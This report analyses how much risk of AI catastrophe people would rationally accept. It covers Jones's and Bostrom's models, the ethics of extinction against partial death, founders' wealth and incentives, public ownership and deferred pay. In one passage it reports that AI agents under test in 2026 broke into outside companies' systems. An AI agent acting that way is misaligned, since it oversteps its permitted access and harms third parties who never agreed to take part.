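Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much a selfish representative person would spend to make it safer. At the $10 million value of a life used earlier, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

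In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending a full year's economic output on safety would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of output on safety every year for the decade. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

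Nobody knows the true values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations across a wide range of possible values. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the remaining third, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. If the initial risk in the main example were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount would be zero.

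The people in these calculations care only about themselves, yet they would usually spend heavily on safety. Jones thinks the real world is very likely spending too little, and he ends by mentioning "huge externalities" in what AI labs do. His model has only one decision-maker, so it cannot show that these externalities exist, but it does give a level of spending to compare against. If people who shared fully in both gain and loss would spend 8% of output on safety, and the world actually spends a tiny fraction of that, the shortfall could come from labs ignoring other people's losses. It could also come from the ignorance that Barnett emphasizes, since people who underestimate a risk also spend too little on reducing it.

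### A 97% chance for everyone or certain death for 97%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of disaster in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter on the paper thought this exposed a serious problem and asked readers to compare two launches:

- In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies. Otherwise everyone can expect to live 1,400 years.
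- In the second, 97% of people are certain to die, and chance determines who they are. The other 3% can expect to live 1,400 years.

Each person has the same odds in both cases. A 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, two more than people have without superintelligence. If life expectancy is all that matters, the two launches are equally good, and both are slightly better than doing nothing.

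The commenter expected almost everyone to find the second launch horrifying. With today's population, it would kill nearly 7.8 billion people so that 240 million could live longer. Yet the first launch seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the second would leave 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild. The commenter concluded that people who reject the second launch should also reject the first.

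The challenge doesn't depend on so extreme a number. At a 1% risk, the matching launch would be certain to kill 80 million people, about as many as died in the Second World War. Most governments would refuse to do that even for a cure for aging. (Bostrom could point out that about as many people die every 15 months anyway.)

Bostrom replied that the basic model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include some of what the first one leaves out, such as risk aversion. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the results were the same by some measure. He noted that random selection gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, and some people care about equality of outcomes too.

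The first reply is correct, but the commenter pointed out that the same comparison applies, with smaller numbers, to the later models. In one case, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. The best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. The question is again whether it would be acceptable to kill 32% of humanity for certain.

The other two replies are stronger. If a launch kills 97% of people so that the rest can live longer, the survivors benefit from a launch that sacrificed the others, whereas nobody benefits if everyone dies. A person could therefore reject the launch that kills 97% because it sacrifices some people to others, and that reason wouldn't apply to the other launch. So rejecting one doesn't strictly commit anyone to rejecting the other.

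But this defense does not remove what is especially bad about the first launch, which is that it could end humanity. A calculation based only on each person's odds leaves that out, as does the ex ante contractualist test in the last section, because it also looks at people's prospects one at a time.

Jones acknowledges this limit in his own model, which treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He says many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for this could lower the cut-offs. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary explanation for this feeling. A population can recover if a tenth of its members die each generation, but one that runs a 10% risk of losing everyone each generation will almost certainly die out eventually, even though each member's risk is the same.

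### Equity against catastrophe avoidance

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that two reasonable attitudes to public danger conflict. One is equity, which here means preferring to spread a risk of death evenly. The other is catastrophe avoidance, or preferring several small accidents to one large one if the expected number of deaths is the same.

Suppose two miners are underground. Under one plan, one miner is certain to die and the other is safe. Under a second plan, each has a separate 50% chance of dying. One miner dies on average under either plan, but the second plan is more equitable because it treats the miners alike. It also has a 25% chance of killing both miners and a 25% chance of killing neither. Someone who prefers the second plan and judges outcomes only by the number of deaths must think that an equal chance of two deaths or none is better than one certain death,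 whereas catastrophe avoidance means preferring the one certain death.

The conflict arises because the miners' risks are separate and only the number of deaths counts. A coin toss could instead decide which miner dies, giving them equal chances and ensuring that they don't both die. Or it could decide whether both die or both live.

| Plan | Each miner's chance of dying | Chance that both die | Chance that both have the same fate |
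|---|---|---|---|
| One named miner dies | 100% for one, 0% for the other | 0% | 0% |
| Separate risks | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Coin toss decides which miner dies | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin toss decides for both together | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The commenter's random 97% is like the coin toss that decides which miner dies, and a risk of extinction is like the toss that decides whether both die. The miners have equal chances in both tosses, so equal chances can't settle which toss is better. Catastrophe avoidance favors the first, while Bostrom's point about equal outcomes favors the second, since the miners live or die together.

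Some parents of young children fly on separate planes for a similar reason. Each parent's risk stays the same, but the children become more likely to lose one parent and much less likely to lose both. The parents accept a greater chance of unequal outcomes because their children depend on at least one of them surviving.

Extinction would be fairer than an accident that killed only people outside AI development, but it would leave nobody to continue human history. Defenders of AI developers argue that the developers would die too, so nobody would escape at another's expense. For anyone who wants to avoid catastrophe, the fact that everyone would die is a reason against taking the risk.

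### People who are not yet born

Future generations depend on the present one as children depend on their parents. Suppose that without superintelligence, eight billion people would be alive at any time for the next million years. For each person alive today, extinction would then prevent a million years of future people's lives, on top of the 40 years that person would lose. If all those years counted equally, and superintelligence benefited only people now alive, the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's basic model would fall from 97% to about 0.14%.

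That figure is too low if superintelligence would also give later generations longer lives, because concern for future people can justify a larger gamble when they would otherwise never receive the benefits. In one of Jones's examples, AI brings unlimited consumption and people have a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. If AI doesn't lengthen life, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%.

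The usual alternative, though, is to launch later. Future generations lose little if superintelligence arrives a few decades late, and they gain a great deal if the delay makes extinction less likely. The commenter who posed the 97% challenge considered what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, a selfish population launches after about nine years, when the risk is 32%, and can expect 774 years of life. By Bostrom's formula, giving up a tenth of those years would let people wait about 22 years, so a fairly small concern for the future would halve the risk of ending humanity, to 16%.

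In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom for leaving out people who don't exist yet. He finds the omission surprising because Bostrom's earlier work helped establish longtermism, the view that the far future should matter greatly in decisions made now. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only people who already exist and leaves the wider view for later work. Häggström replies that misaligned AI might destroy everything before that work appears, and that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first.

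He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that humanity should hurry toward superintelligence, and the modest one is that hurrying would be best if only the interests of living people counted.

Bostrom answered similar complaints in the discussion of his paper. He said he would not endorse this narrow view all things considered, but thought it was worth studying separately because it could be part of a more complicated ethical position. He had written equally one-sided papers about the far future. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

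That seems a fair defense of the calculation. Modeling living people's interests is a reasonable way to check critics' claim that living people would obviously be better off without superintelligence. The defense works less well for the surgery comparison, which Bostrom states without qualification in the first lines of the paper. A reader could easily miss that the comparison leaves out the future people who would never be born if superintelligence killed everyone, a loss that a failed operation doesn't involve.

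Häggström's other main objection concerns what living people want. He expects that if someone asked average people what risk of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would not say 95%, or 20%, or even 1%. This is a guess, and people might answer differently if they were ill or had thought about it for longer. But it identifies an assumption that even full overlap leaves in place. Two people can face the same danger and stand to gain the same 1,360 years, and one of them may not want those years. (Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a real surgeon would have to obtain.)

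If the people who gain from AI were also the people who bear its risks, there would be no conflict between insiders and outsiders, but the gamble could still be a bad one. Ten friends who pool their savings equally and bet everything on one spin of a roulette wheel have no conflict of interest, but they are still making a bad bet. It is worse if their children were counting on the savings.

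## Differences in wealth and protection

People differ in what they would gain from AI and what they would lose in a disaster. Someone who owns part of an AI company gains more from its success than someone who only uses its chatbot. Rich people also have less use for extra money, and most disasters threaten them less. Group overlap can hold despite these differences, because the user still gains something and the owner can still die. Proportional overlap probably can't, because the differences give people different ratios of gain to loss.

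### Who owns the companies

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It sold them at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). Its seven co-founders own about 240 million shares each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, estimated from the company's October filing that each founder owned about 1.4% of the company and that together they owned about 10%. At $83 a share, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion, or about $140 billion for all seven.

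Other companies own larger stakes. Fortune (2026) reported estimates in June that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was in the mid-to-high teens as a percentage. According to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), Microsoft holds 27% of OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26%, although the Microsoft figure dates from an October 2025 restructuring and may have changed. Amazon and Microsoft have millions of shareholders, many of whom invest through pension funds, so many people gain a little when these AI companies do well.

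Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on sale for ordinary investors. That is at most 196 million shares, fewer than any one of the seven founders owns. The new investors paid the full market price, so they gain only if the company does better than the market expected.

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the listing price, the pledges would total about $112 billion, or $14 for each person alive. Divided among the poorest billion people, that would be $112 each. But the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

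A pledge could also affect how a founder judges a release. If a release would raise the company's value by 10%, a founder who cares only about the money they will keep would count only $400 million of a $2 billion gain. But a founder who enjoys deciding which causes receive the money may value the other $1.6 billion almost as much. Founders can also give away their shares and keep their say in the company.

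Ownership by a charity doesn't benefit outsiders until the charity spends the money. The OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Those grants come to about half a cent for each person alive. The foundation may give far more in future, and selling such a large stake quickly would be difficult.

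### Extra money matters less to the rich

A $20 billion stake may give a founder less reason to take risks than it seems to, because the founder already has more money than anyone can easily spend and would lose a very comfortable life in a disaster.

In Bostrom's summary, the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in 2007 that richer societies spend a larger share of their income on health because extra consumption quickly becomes less valuable as people get richer, while extra years of life remain valuable. Jones later applied this idea to dangerous technologies and found that a society may do best to slow or stop some of them as it gets richer. The same reasoning applies to rich and poor people living at the same time, if they are otherwise alike.

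Suppose a year of life gives a person 7 − 1/*c* units of satisfaction, where *c* is their consumption as a multiple of the American average, and death gives zero. This is Jones's formula with a coefficient of risk aversion of 2. The constant 7 makes a year of life worth six years of consumption to an average American, as in the last section. The table shows the highest risk of death that different people should accept if more money is the only benefit.

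| Present consumption | Satisfaction per year | Highest risk for doubling consumption | Highest risk for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the average | 3 | 40% | 57% |
| Average | 6 | 7.7% | 14% |
| 10 times the average | 6.9 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 times the average | 6.999 | 0.007% | 0.014% |

(Jones's limit of 7.1% for unlimited consumption is half the 14% here because people in that model would have become richer even without AI.)

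A person with 10 times the average income gets only 15% more satisfaction from a year of life than the average person, but would pay about 115 times as much to avoid the same small risk of dying. Someone with 1,000 times the average income shouldn't accept even a 1-in-7,000 chance of death for any amount of money.

The result depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If the coefficient for this is 1, the average person should accept a risk of about 10% to double their consumption, and someone with 1,000 times the average should accept about 5%. The rich should still be more cautious, but by a factor of two instead of 1,000.

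On money alone, then, founders may have less reason to gamble than employees who hope to become rich, although the externality objection is usually about billionaires. If an engineer lives on twice the average and a successful release would raise that to 40 times the average, then with a coefficient of 2 the engineer should accept a risk of up to 6.8%. That is nearly 1,000 times the risk the founder should accept to double a fortune.

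### Why a rich founder might still take the risk

The table assumes that a founder who holds back stays rich. If holding back would ruin the company, the founder might fall from 1,000 times the average wealth to the average. Avoiding that fall is worth a risk of up to 14%, about 2,000 times the largest risk worth taking to double the fortune. Anthropic's filing describes a business exposed to this kind of pressure. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals without it.

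Selling some shares would remove most of the pressure. A founder with enough money in other investments to live on 100 times the average, whatever happened to the company, should accept a risk of only about 0.13% to keep the rest. A stock market listing makes such sales easier, so it could make founders more careful. The filing lists all seven Anthropic founders as selling shareholders, but existing owners supplied only about 24 million of the 980 million shares sold, so the founders kept nearly all their stakes.

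Some rewards also keep their value as a person gets richer. One is the distinction of having built the first superintelligence, which money can't buy and only the first to build it can have. Suppose being first would give the founder on 1,000 times the average an extra half unit of satisfaction a year, as much as the average American would get from doubling their consumption. The founder's limit would then rise from 0.007% to about 6.7%. A fairly ordinary amount of ambition can therefore outweigh the caution that comes with wealth.

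Rank and power also distort the decision because, unlike money from useful products, they come largely from other people's losses. A company that sells a cure benefits both its founder and the patient, but when one founder comes first, the others fall behind, and their loss offsets much of the winner's satisfaction. Power can be worse, because people lose whatever control someone else gains over them. A founder who counts these rewards will have a higher ratio of gain to loss than society does, even if money no longer matters to them.

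Bostrom acknowledges that participants in a successful launch "might gain disproportionate profits and glory" but puts this outside the scope of his paper. That is reasonable in a paper about when a launch would best serve the world's population, but it means his results don't show whether the people who control the launch would choose that date.

If AI executives wanted only ordinary profits, the richest of them should refuse almost any risk of dying. Yet several lead companies whose own researchers put the danger above 10%, which complicates Barnett's doubt that executives want control over the world. They may think the danger is much smaller, expect a rival to create it anyway, hope that AI will greatly extend their own lives, or care about being first. Their wealth makes greed a weaker explanation than critics often suppose, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

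### What the poor stand to gain

The limits in the table are highest for the poorest people, because doubling a small income improves life a great deal. Bostrom argues that worse-off people have "less to lose and more to gain" from superintelligence, because they have fewer comforts to give up and can expect, on average, to die sooner. He adds that many people who design public policy give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. Giving them this extra weight strengthens the case for taking the gamble.

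Suppose success would give a person 60 good years. By Bostrom's formula, a comfortable person with 45 good years left without it should accept a risk of up to 25%. A poor person with 30 years left, each half as good, stands to lose the equivalent of 15 good years and so should accept a risk of up to 75%.

The limit depends heavily on the assumption that a hard life is worth half as much as a good one, and some evidence that Bostrom cites for another purpose counts against that assumption. Researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month, and people who answered on the patients' behalf underestimated how reluctant they were. These patients were old and ill, not necessarily poor, but comfortable people may similarly underestimate how much poor people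 value their remaining time. If a year of the poor person's life is worth eleven-twelfths of a good year, the limit falls from 75% to 54%.

The risk that the poor person would accept also depends on their chance of receiving the benefits. If they have only a one-in-four chance of getting the treatment and otherwise live as before, the most risk they would accept falls further, to about 23%. The comfortable person, who is sure to get it, would now accept slightly more. So the claim that the poor have most to gain holds only if someone makes sure that they share in the benefits, and developers who use it to justify a release should be able to say who will do this.

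If the benefits do reach the poor, a cautious rich founder could hold back a system that most people would want. A founder who already has excellent doctors and every comfort may see little reason to hurry. Holding the system back would then be a false alarm that harms other people, though the ambitious founder in the earlier example would be less likely to make this mistake.

### Protection in a disaster short of extinction

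Extinction would kill rich and poor alike. In disasters that some people survive, money can buy distance from the danger, medical care, or a home with its own power supply. COVID-19 spread to nearly everyone, as an AI-designed virus might, but it did not kill rich and poor people at the same rate.

*Association between median household income, state Medicaid expansion status, and COVID-19 outcomes* reports about 113 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people in the poorest quarter of US counties and about 72 in the richest quarter. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the counties, the poorest quarter still had a 22% higher risk. Counties contain both rich and poor people, so these figures can't show whether the people who died were poor.

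Dutch researchers had records for individuals. *Quantifying the Health Burden of COVID-19* counted 12,778 deaths in the lowest income group and 4,806 in the highest, and the gap remained after vaccines arrived. These are raw counts, and *Quantifying income inequality in years of life lost to COVID-19* (Issa, Wouterse and colleagues, 2023) emphasizes that poor people were often in worse health before the pandemic. Access to a hospital bed explains only part of the difference. After allowing for differences in testing and admission to hospital or intensive care, *From test to rest* still found that people in the lowest income group were 83% more likely to die with COVID-19 than people in the highest.

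Some of the gap appeared as the pandemic went on. Rich urban counties in the United States suffered heavily at first but cut their death toll by more than half by the end of 2020 (Dukhovnov and Barbieri, 2021, *Impact of COVID-19 Mortality on U.S. Life Expectancy by Socioeconomic Rank*). In California, excess deaths among people who had not finished high school rose from 21 per million in March and April to 72 per million between May and August (*Excess Mortality in California During the Coronavirus Disease 2019 Pandemic*), while the statewide rate roughly doubled. A likely reason is that many better-paid people could work from home while others had to go back to shops, farms and factories.

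In South Korea, people with lower incomes caught COVID-19 more often but were no more likely to die of it, according to *The Effects of Income Level on Susceptibility to COVID-19 and COVID-19 Morbidity/Mortality*. The paper's explanation is that the government's management of the pandemic may have weakened the link between income and death. If so, unequal protection depends partly on policy.

Insiders who are better protected from a disaster will accept a higher risk of it, even if they gain no more than anyone else. Suppose success is worth 1% of a life to each person, and a disaster would kill 10% of outsiders but only 5% of insiders. Weighing that gain against the chance of dying, an outsider would accept a risk of disaster of up to about 9%, and an insider up to about 17%. Developers might also see a disaster coming before the public does, which would give them more time to reach safety.

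The pandemic is an imperfect guide to AI. Money is little use if banks and supply chains stop working, and a remote house wouldn't protect anyone from an AI system that was trying to kill every human. Insiders could even be in more danger than others if, for example, someone attacked their data centers. Developers can therefore more plausibly claim to share the risk of the worst disasters than of those that a rich person could survive by waiting somewhere safe.

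Harm can also fall on outsiders who aren't poor. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were testing broke into the systems of outside companies, as all four developers confirmed. The developers had chosen to run the tests and learned from them, though they also faced embarrassment and legal trouble. The outside companies had not agreed to take part, and they had to deal with the break-ins. They may use AI themselves and profit from it in other ways, so group overlap could hold for AI as a whole, but the risk from those particular tests did not fall on them and the developers alike.

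### Compensation and shared ownership

If a developer's test leads to a break-in at a company, the company can add up its costs and bill the developer. If the developer pays in full, the people who chose to run the test bear the loss, and their ratio of gain to loss comes closer to society's. This works because the victim is known, money can repair most of the damage, and both sides still exist afterward.

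When a disaster kills people, a court can order payment to their families but can't compensate the dead. Victims can benefit only from money paid before the disaster. At the value of a life used earlier, compensating each person for a 1% risk of death would take $100,000. Anthropic could not pay that much. If its owners sold the company for $1.5 trillion and divided the money among everyone alive, each person would receive about $190, enough at that rate to compensate for a risk of about 2 in 100,000.

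Poor people would accept the risk for less money, which creates a different problem. Under the formula behind the table, someone living on a quarter of the average would accept a small risk of death for about one thirty-second of what the average person would require. A developer could therefore pay the poor very little and still leave them no worse off by their own judgment. Their agreement, like that of Hansson's lower class, would partly reflect how little they had.

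Wider ownership of AI companies would spread the gains to more people. Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares, subject to shareholders' approval, to a fund that could support nonprofits or pay particular groups directly. Its board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). At the listing price, the first 5% is worth about $70 billion, or $9 for each person in the world.

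Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that goes much further. It would tax AI companies to create a public fund that pays dividends (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to give half their stock to such a fund.

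Half of Anthropic would be worth $750 billion, or about $2,200 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each would receive about $90. If a release then raised the company's value by 10%, each American's dividend would rise by about $9 a year. Suppose it also let the founder, who consumes 1,000 times the average, consume 10% more. In Jones's formula, this would add as much to the founder's satisfaction as about $5 a year would add to an average person's, so the average American would gain more satisfaction from the $9 than the founder would from a much larger sum.

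Shared ownership could therefore bring people's financial ratios much closer together without making them equally rich. It wouldn't spread the prestige of being first, and it wouldn't justify much danger, since the average American would accept only about a 1 in 38,000 risk of death for $9 a year. A release with a 1% risk of extinction would need a much larger benefit, such as longer lives, to justify it.

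A public stake in AI companies could also make the government less willing to say no to them. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the state would have an incentive to keep the companies from failing. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation. In this report's terms, the government would become an insider. That might be harmless if its threshold moved only because citizens gained more, but it would be harmful if officials came to depend on the revenue and stopped counting the danger to people's lives.

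Even a perfectly fair share of the profits wouldn't reduce the losses in a catastrophe, and people who die can't collect dividends. Paying people beforehand can make up for only a limited risk, because money can improve a life only so much. Based on the numbers in the table, no sum would persuade an average American to accept more than a 14% chance of death. In a disaster that some people could survive, public protection, such as vaccines and emergency power for people who can't afford their own, would do more than dividends to equalize the losses.

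## Differences in when gains and losses arrive

A 20-year-old and an 80-year-old with the same income and access to treatment can want different things from an AI release. A founder can also make a fortune years before a danger appears, and people born later may face that danger after others have enjoyed the gains.

### The old and the young

Bostrom's basic rule compares the years people have left without a launch with the years they would have if the launch succeeded. It applies to individuals as well as to the average person.

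Suppose an old person has 8 years left, a young person has 60, and a successful AI launch would give each of them 20 more. The old person should accept a risk of disaster of up to 1 − 8/28, or about 71%, and the young person up to 1 − 60/80, or 25%. Both would gain the same amount and die in the same disaster, but the young person would lose 52 more years. At a risk of 40%, a launch adds 8.8 years to the old person's life expectancy and takes 12 from the young person's.

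The limits come closer together if the gain is very large. If success would give both people 1,400 years, the old person accepts a risk of up to 99% and the young person up to 96%. They nearly agree about whether to launch, but not about when. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's formula, the old person's best choice is then to launch at once, while the young person's is to wait about 13 years, until the risk is 13%. That wait raises the young person's life expectancy from 700 years to almost 1,000 but cuts the old person's from 700 to about 250, because the old person has only a one-in-five chance of living to see the launch.

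The formula uses the same chance of dying for every year of a person's life. Young people are very unlikely to die in the next decade, so they should wait even longer than the formula implies.

Bearing the risk themselves therefore restrains some decision-makers more than others. An 80-year-old head of state and a 30-year-old engineer would both die if humanity went extinct, but the head of state has far fewer years to lose and less time to wait for the odds of survival to improve.

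### Priority for the worse off

Bostrom accepts that no single launch date is best for everyone. He writes that, other things equal, old and sick people should prefer an earlier date. He adds that giving more weight to the worse off would shorten the recommended delay, partly because many of them would not live to see a safer launch.

If half the population is old, with 8 years left to live, and half is young, with 60, as before, the launch date that gives the highest average life expectancy is about three years away. If each year of an old person's life counts double, the best date is only about one year away. The risk is then still about 45%, whereas the young half would have waited until it fell to 13%.

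Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, and so less reason to wait, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average years left is smaller.

Who counts as worse off also depends on how one compares a long life with a short one. Bostrom considers four views.

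| What makes a person worse off | Who mainly receives extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | The old | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | The young | Later |
| Having a short life in total | Older people in rich countries, but unclear in poor ones | Earlier in rich countries |
| Dying before about 70 | The young | Much later |

Bostrom rejects the view that people who have lived fewer years have a stronger claim. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30, and there is only one dose of a treatment that would let either of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the dose just for having lived fewer years.

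He calls the last view in the table the "full cup", because it treats a life as a cup that is full at about 70, after which further years add little. This reverses the argument for hurrying. If years after 70 count for nothing, a 75-year-old has no years to lose in a disaster. A 20-year-old who can expect to live 47 of the 50 years before 70 could gain at most 3, and so should accept a risk of no more than 1 − 47/50, or 6%, though a better quality of life could still justify a higher risk. Nearly all the loss would fall on the young, who also count as the worse off because some of them will die before 70, while the old have already passed it.

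Bostrom replies that the full cup argument rests on confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. If superintelligence restored people's health and kept their friends alive too, he sees no reason why their years would stop being valuable at 70. This is a good answer to the claim that later years are worthless, but it doesn't answer the more moderate view that dying at 10 is a greater misfortune than dying at 80. Bostrom ranks people by the lives they would have without superintelligence, which often makes the old count as worse off. But after a failed launch, the 10-year-old would have had the shortest life of anyone in this example, so someone who judges ex post could give priority to the child.

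### Families, and deciders who can afford to wait

A grandmother with eight years left to live may prefer to delay an AI launch for her grandson's sake, but Bostrom points out that her grandson may want to hurry it for hers. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out across the population. Giving the old extra weight also gives extra weight to the grandchildren they care about, which he thinks might favor a slightly later launch.

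Affection can reduce the disagreement within a family, even if it doesn't change the best date for the population. Suppose the grandmother has 8 years left and the grandson has 60, a successful launch would give each of them 20 more, and each cares about the other's years as much as their own. Together they have 68 years without a launch and 108 if it succeeds, so both would accept a risk of up to 37%. If they each considered only their own years, she would accept up to 71% and he would accept up to 25%. With three grandsons, the family's limit falls to about 30%. People without close relatives of another generation have less reason to compromise.

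Bostrom also worries about a delay that never ends. People could keep putting off something unpleasant, like a swimmer who keeps deciding to enter the cold water in a minute. The people in charge may also always be healthy and fairly young. They would prefer to wait for decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons for waiting may have replaced them.

The second cause can produce a long delay even if everyone is rational. For example, the members of a council might always be about 30, with a 0.1% chance of dying each year. They gain by waiting another year as long as the risk from a launch falls by more than about 0.1 percentage points in that year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, they wait about 37 years, until it reaches 1%, and by then almost everyone who was old at the start has died.

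Many young people would welcome this delay, which does eventually end. An endless delay would need a further cause, such as the swimmer's procrastination. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent one, so he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

### Early payment and late danger

An AI release can make its developer rich within months, while the danger from it builds over years. For example, the system might help design a successor that proves uncontrollable. The threshold formula given earlier assumes that people receive their gain only if no disaster follows. But a founder who sells shares at release gets the money whether or not a disaster follows, and can enjoy it until one does.

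A founder might stand to gain 10 from a release and lose 90 if a disaster follows ten years later. If the gain also takes ten years and depends on there being no disaster, the founder would accept up to a 10% chance of disaster. That limit rises if the founder receives the gain sooner, and rises further if the founder discounts the future.

| When the founder receives the gain | Yearly discount rate | Highest risk worth taking |
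|---|---|---|
| After ten years, if there has been no disaster | Any | 10% |
| At release | None | 11% |
| At release | 3% | 15% |
| At release | 10% | 29% |
| Four years after release | 10% | 20% |

At a 10% discount rate, a loss of 90 in ten years weighs only as much as a loss of about 35 today, and 10/35 is about 29%. Outsiders who must wait ten years for cures discount their gains and losses equally, so their limit doesn't change. (An investor with eight years left may not expect to be alive for the disaster at all.)

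Buyers who understood the danger would pay less for the shares, so a founder who sold early would bear some of the cost at once. But founders usually know more about their systems than buyers do. As the last section explained, selling shares can also make founders more careful, because they have less to fear if a rival overtakes them. The effect of a sale therefore depends on whether fear of ruin or the hope of cashing out motivates the founder more.

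One remedy is to make insiders wait for their money or hold their shares longer. In the example, a ten-year wait restores the 10% limit if the payment depends on there being no disaster. A four-year wait lowers the limit from 29% to 20%, but the company could cancel that effect by paying 46% more, which is what a founder with a 10% discount rate would demand for waiting.

Making founders wait for their money has some effect even when the danger is extinction, because they can't enjoy the money beforehand. Clawback, a rule that lets a company take back money it has already paid, does nothing if no company survives to use it.

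### What banks learned about delayed pay

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries made bankers wait for part of their pay. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) shows why early payment worried regulators. It covers the top five executives at each of two American investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. Bear Stearns sold itself at a very low price in March 2008, and Lehman went bankrupt that September.

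Between 2000 and 2008, the executive team at Bear Stearns collected about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and the team at Lehman collected about $1 billion. Both sums were more than the teams' holdings had been worth at the start of 2000, which was about $800 million at Bear Stearns and $600 million at Lehman. Neither bank took back any of the bonuses. Shareholders who held on throughout the period lost most of their money. Many people assumed that the executives had been ruined too, because each bank's longtime chief executive lost more than $900 million on paper.

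Long holding periods might not have prevented the crisis, though. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, examined a wider group of American banks and found that chief executives did not sell their shares before or during the crisis. The typical chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay. Yet banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse, with stock returns 9.6 percentage points lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in the executive's stake.

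Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the executives took risks they expected shareholders to welcome, and that the losses surprised them. This looks more like Barnett's knowledge problem than a plan to cash out early. Bebchuk and colleagues agree that the executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman did not foresee the collapse, since they kept so many shares. But executives who don't expect a disaster can still have a reason to raise short-term profits in ways that make one more likely.

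Another weakness of shares as a remedy is that they don't expose executives to other people's losses. In the earlier example of a bank, shareholders gained from a bet that cost depositors more. An executive who holds the bank's shares for 20 years still has a reason to make that bet.

Pensions and other fixed sums that a bank owes its chief executive don't grow when a bet pays off, and the executive may lose them if the bank fails. Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2010), in *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis*, studied 371 American banks and found that those whose chief executives held more of this kind of pay relative to shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default during the crisis. *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (2010) reports a similar pattern for 2007 to 2009.

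Cautious people may prefer such pay, or cautious banks may offer it. Bennett and colleagues tested whether the pay itself made a difference by using variation in pay associated with executives' ages and state income taxes, and the link remained. The test is not decisive, because age may also affect risk-taking in other ways. Still, the evidence suggests that an AI founder should receive part of the delayed reward as a fixed sum that depends on avoiding disaster, not only as shares that can't be sold yet.

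How long pay should be deferred depends on how quickly dangers come to light. In October 2025 Britain cut the time before senior bankers receive their full bonuses from eight years to four, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) explains that firms had recently discovered 70% of the bad outcomes of risky decisions within four years, but less than half within three. Regulators also expect firms to freeze unpaid awards while investigating a banker. AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophic risks, so nobody knows whether most of the dangers would come to light within four years or almost none.

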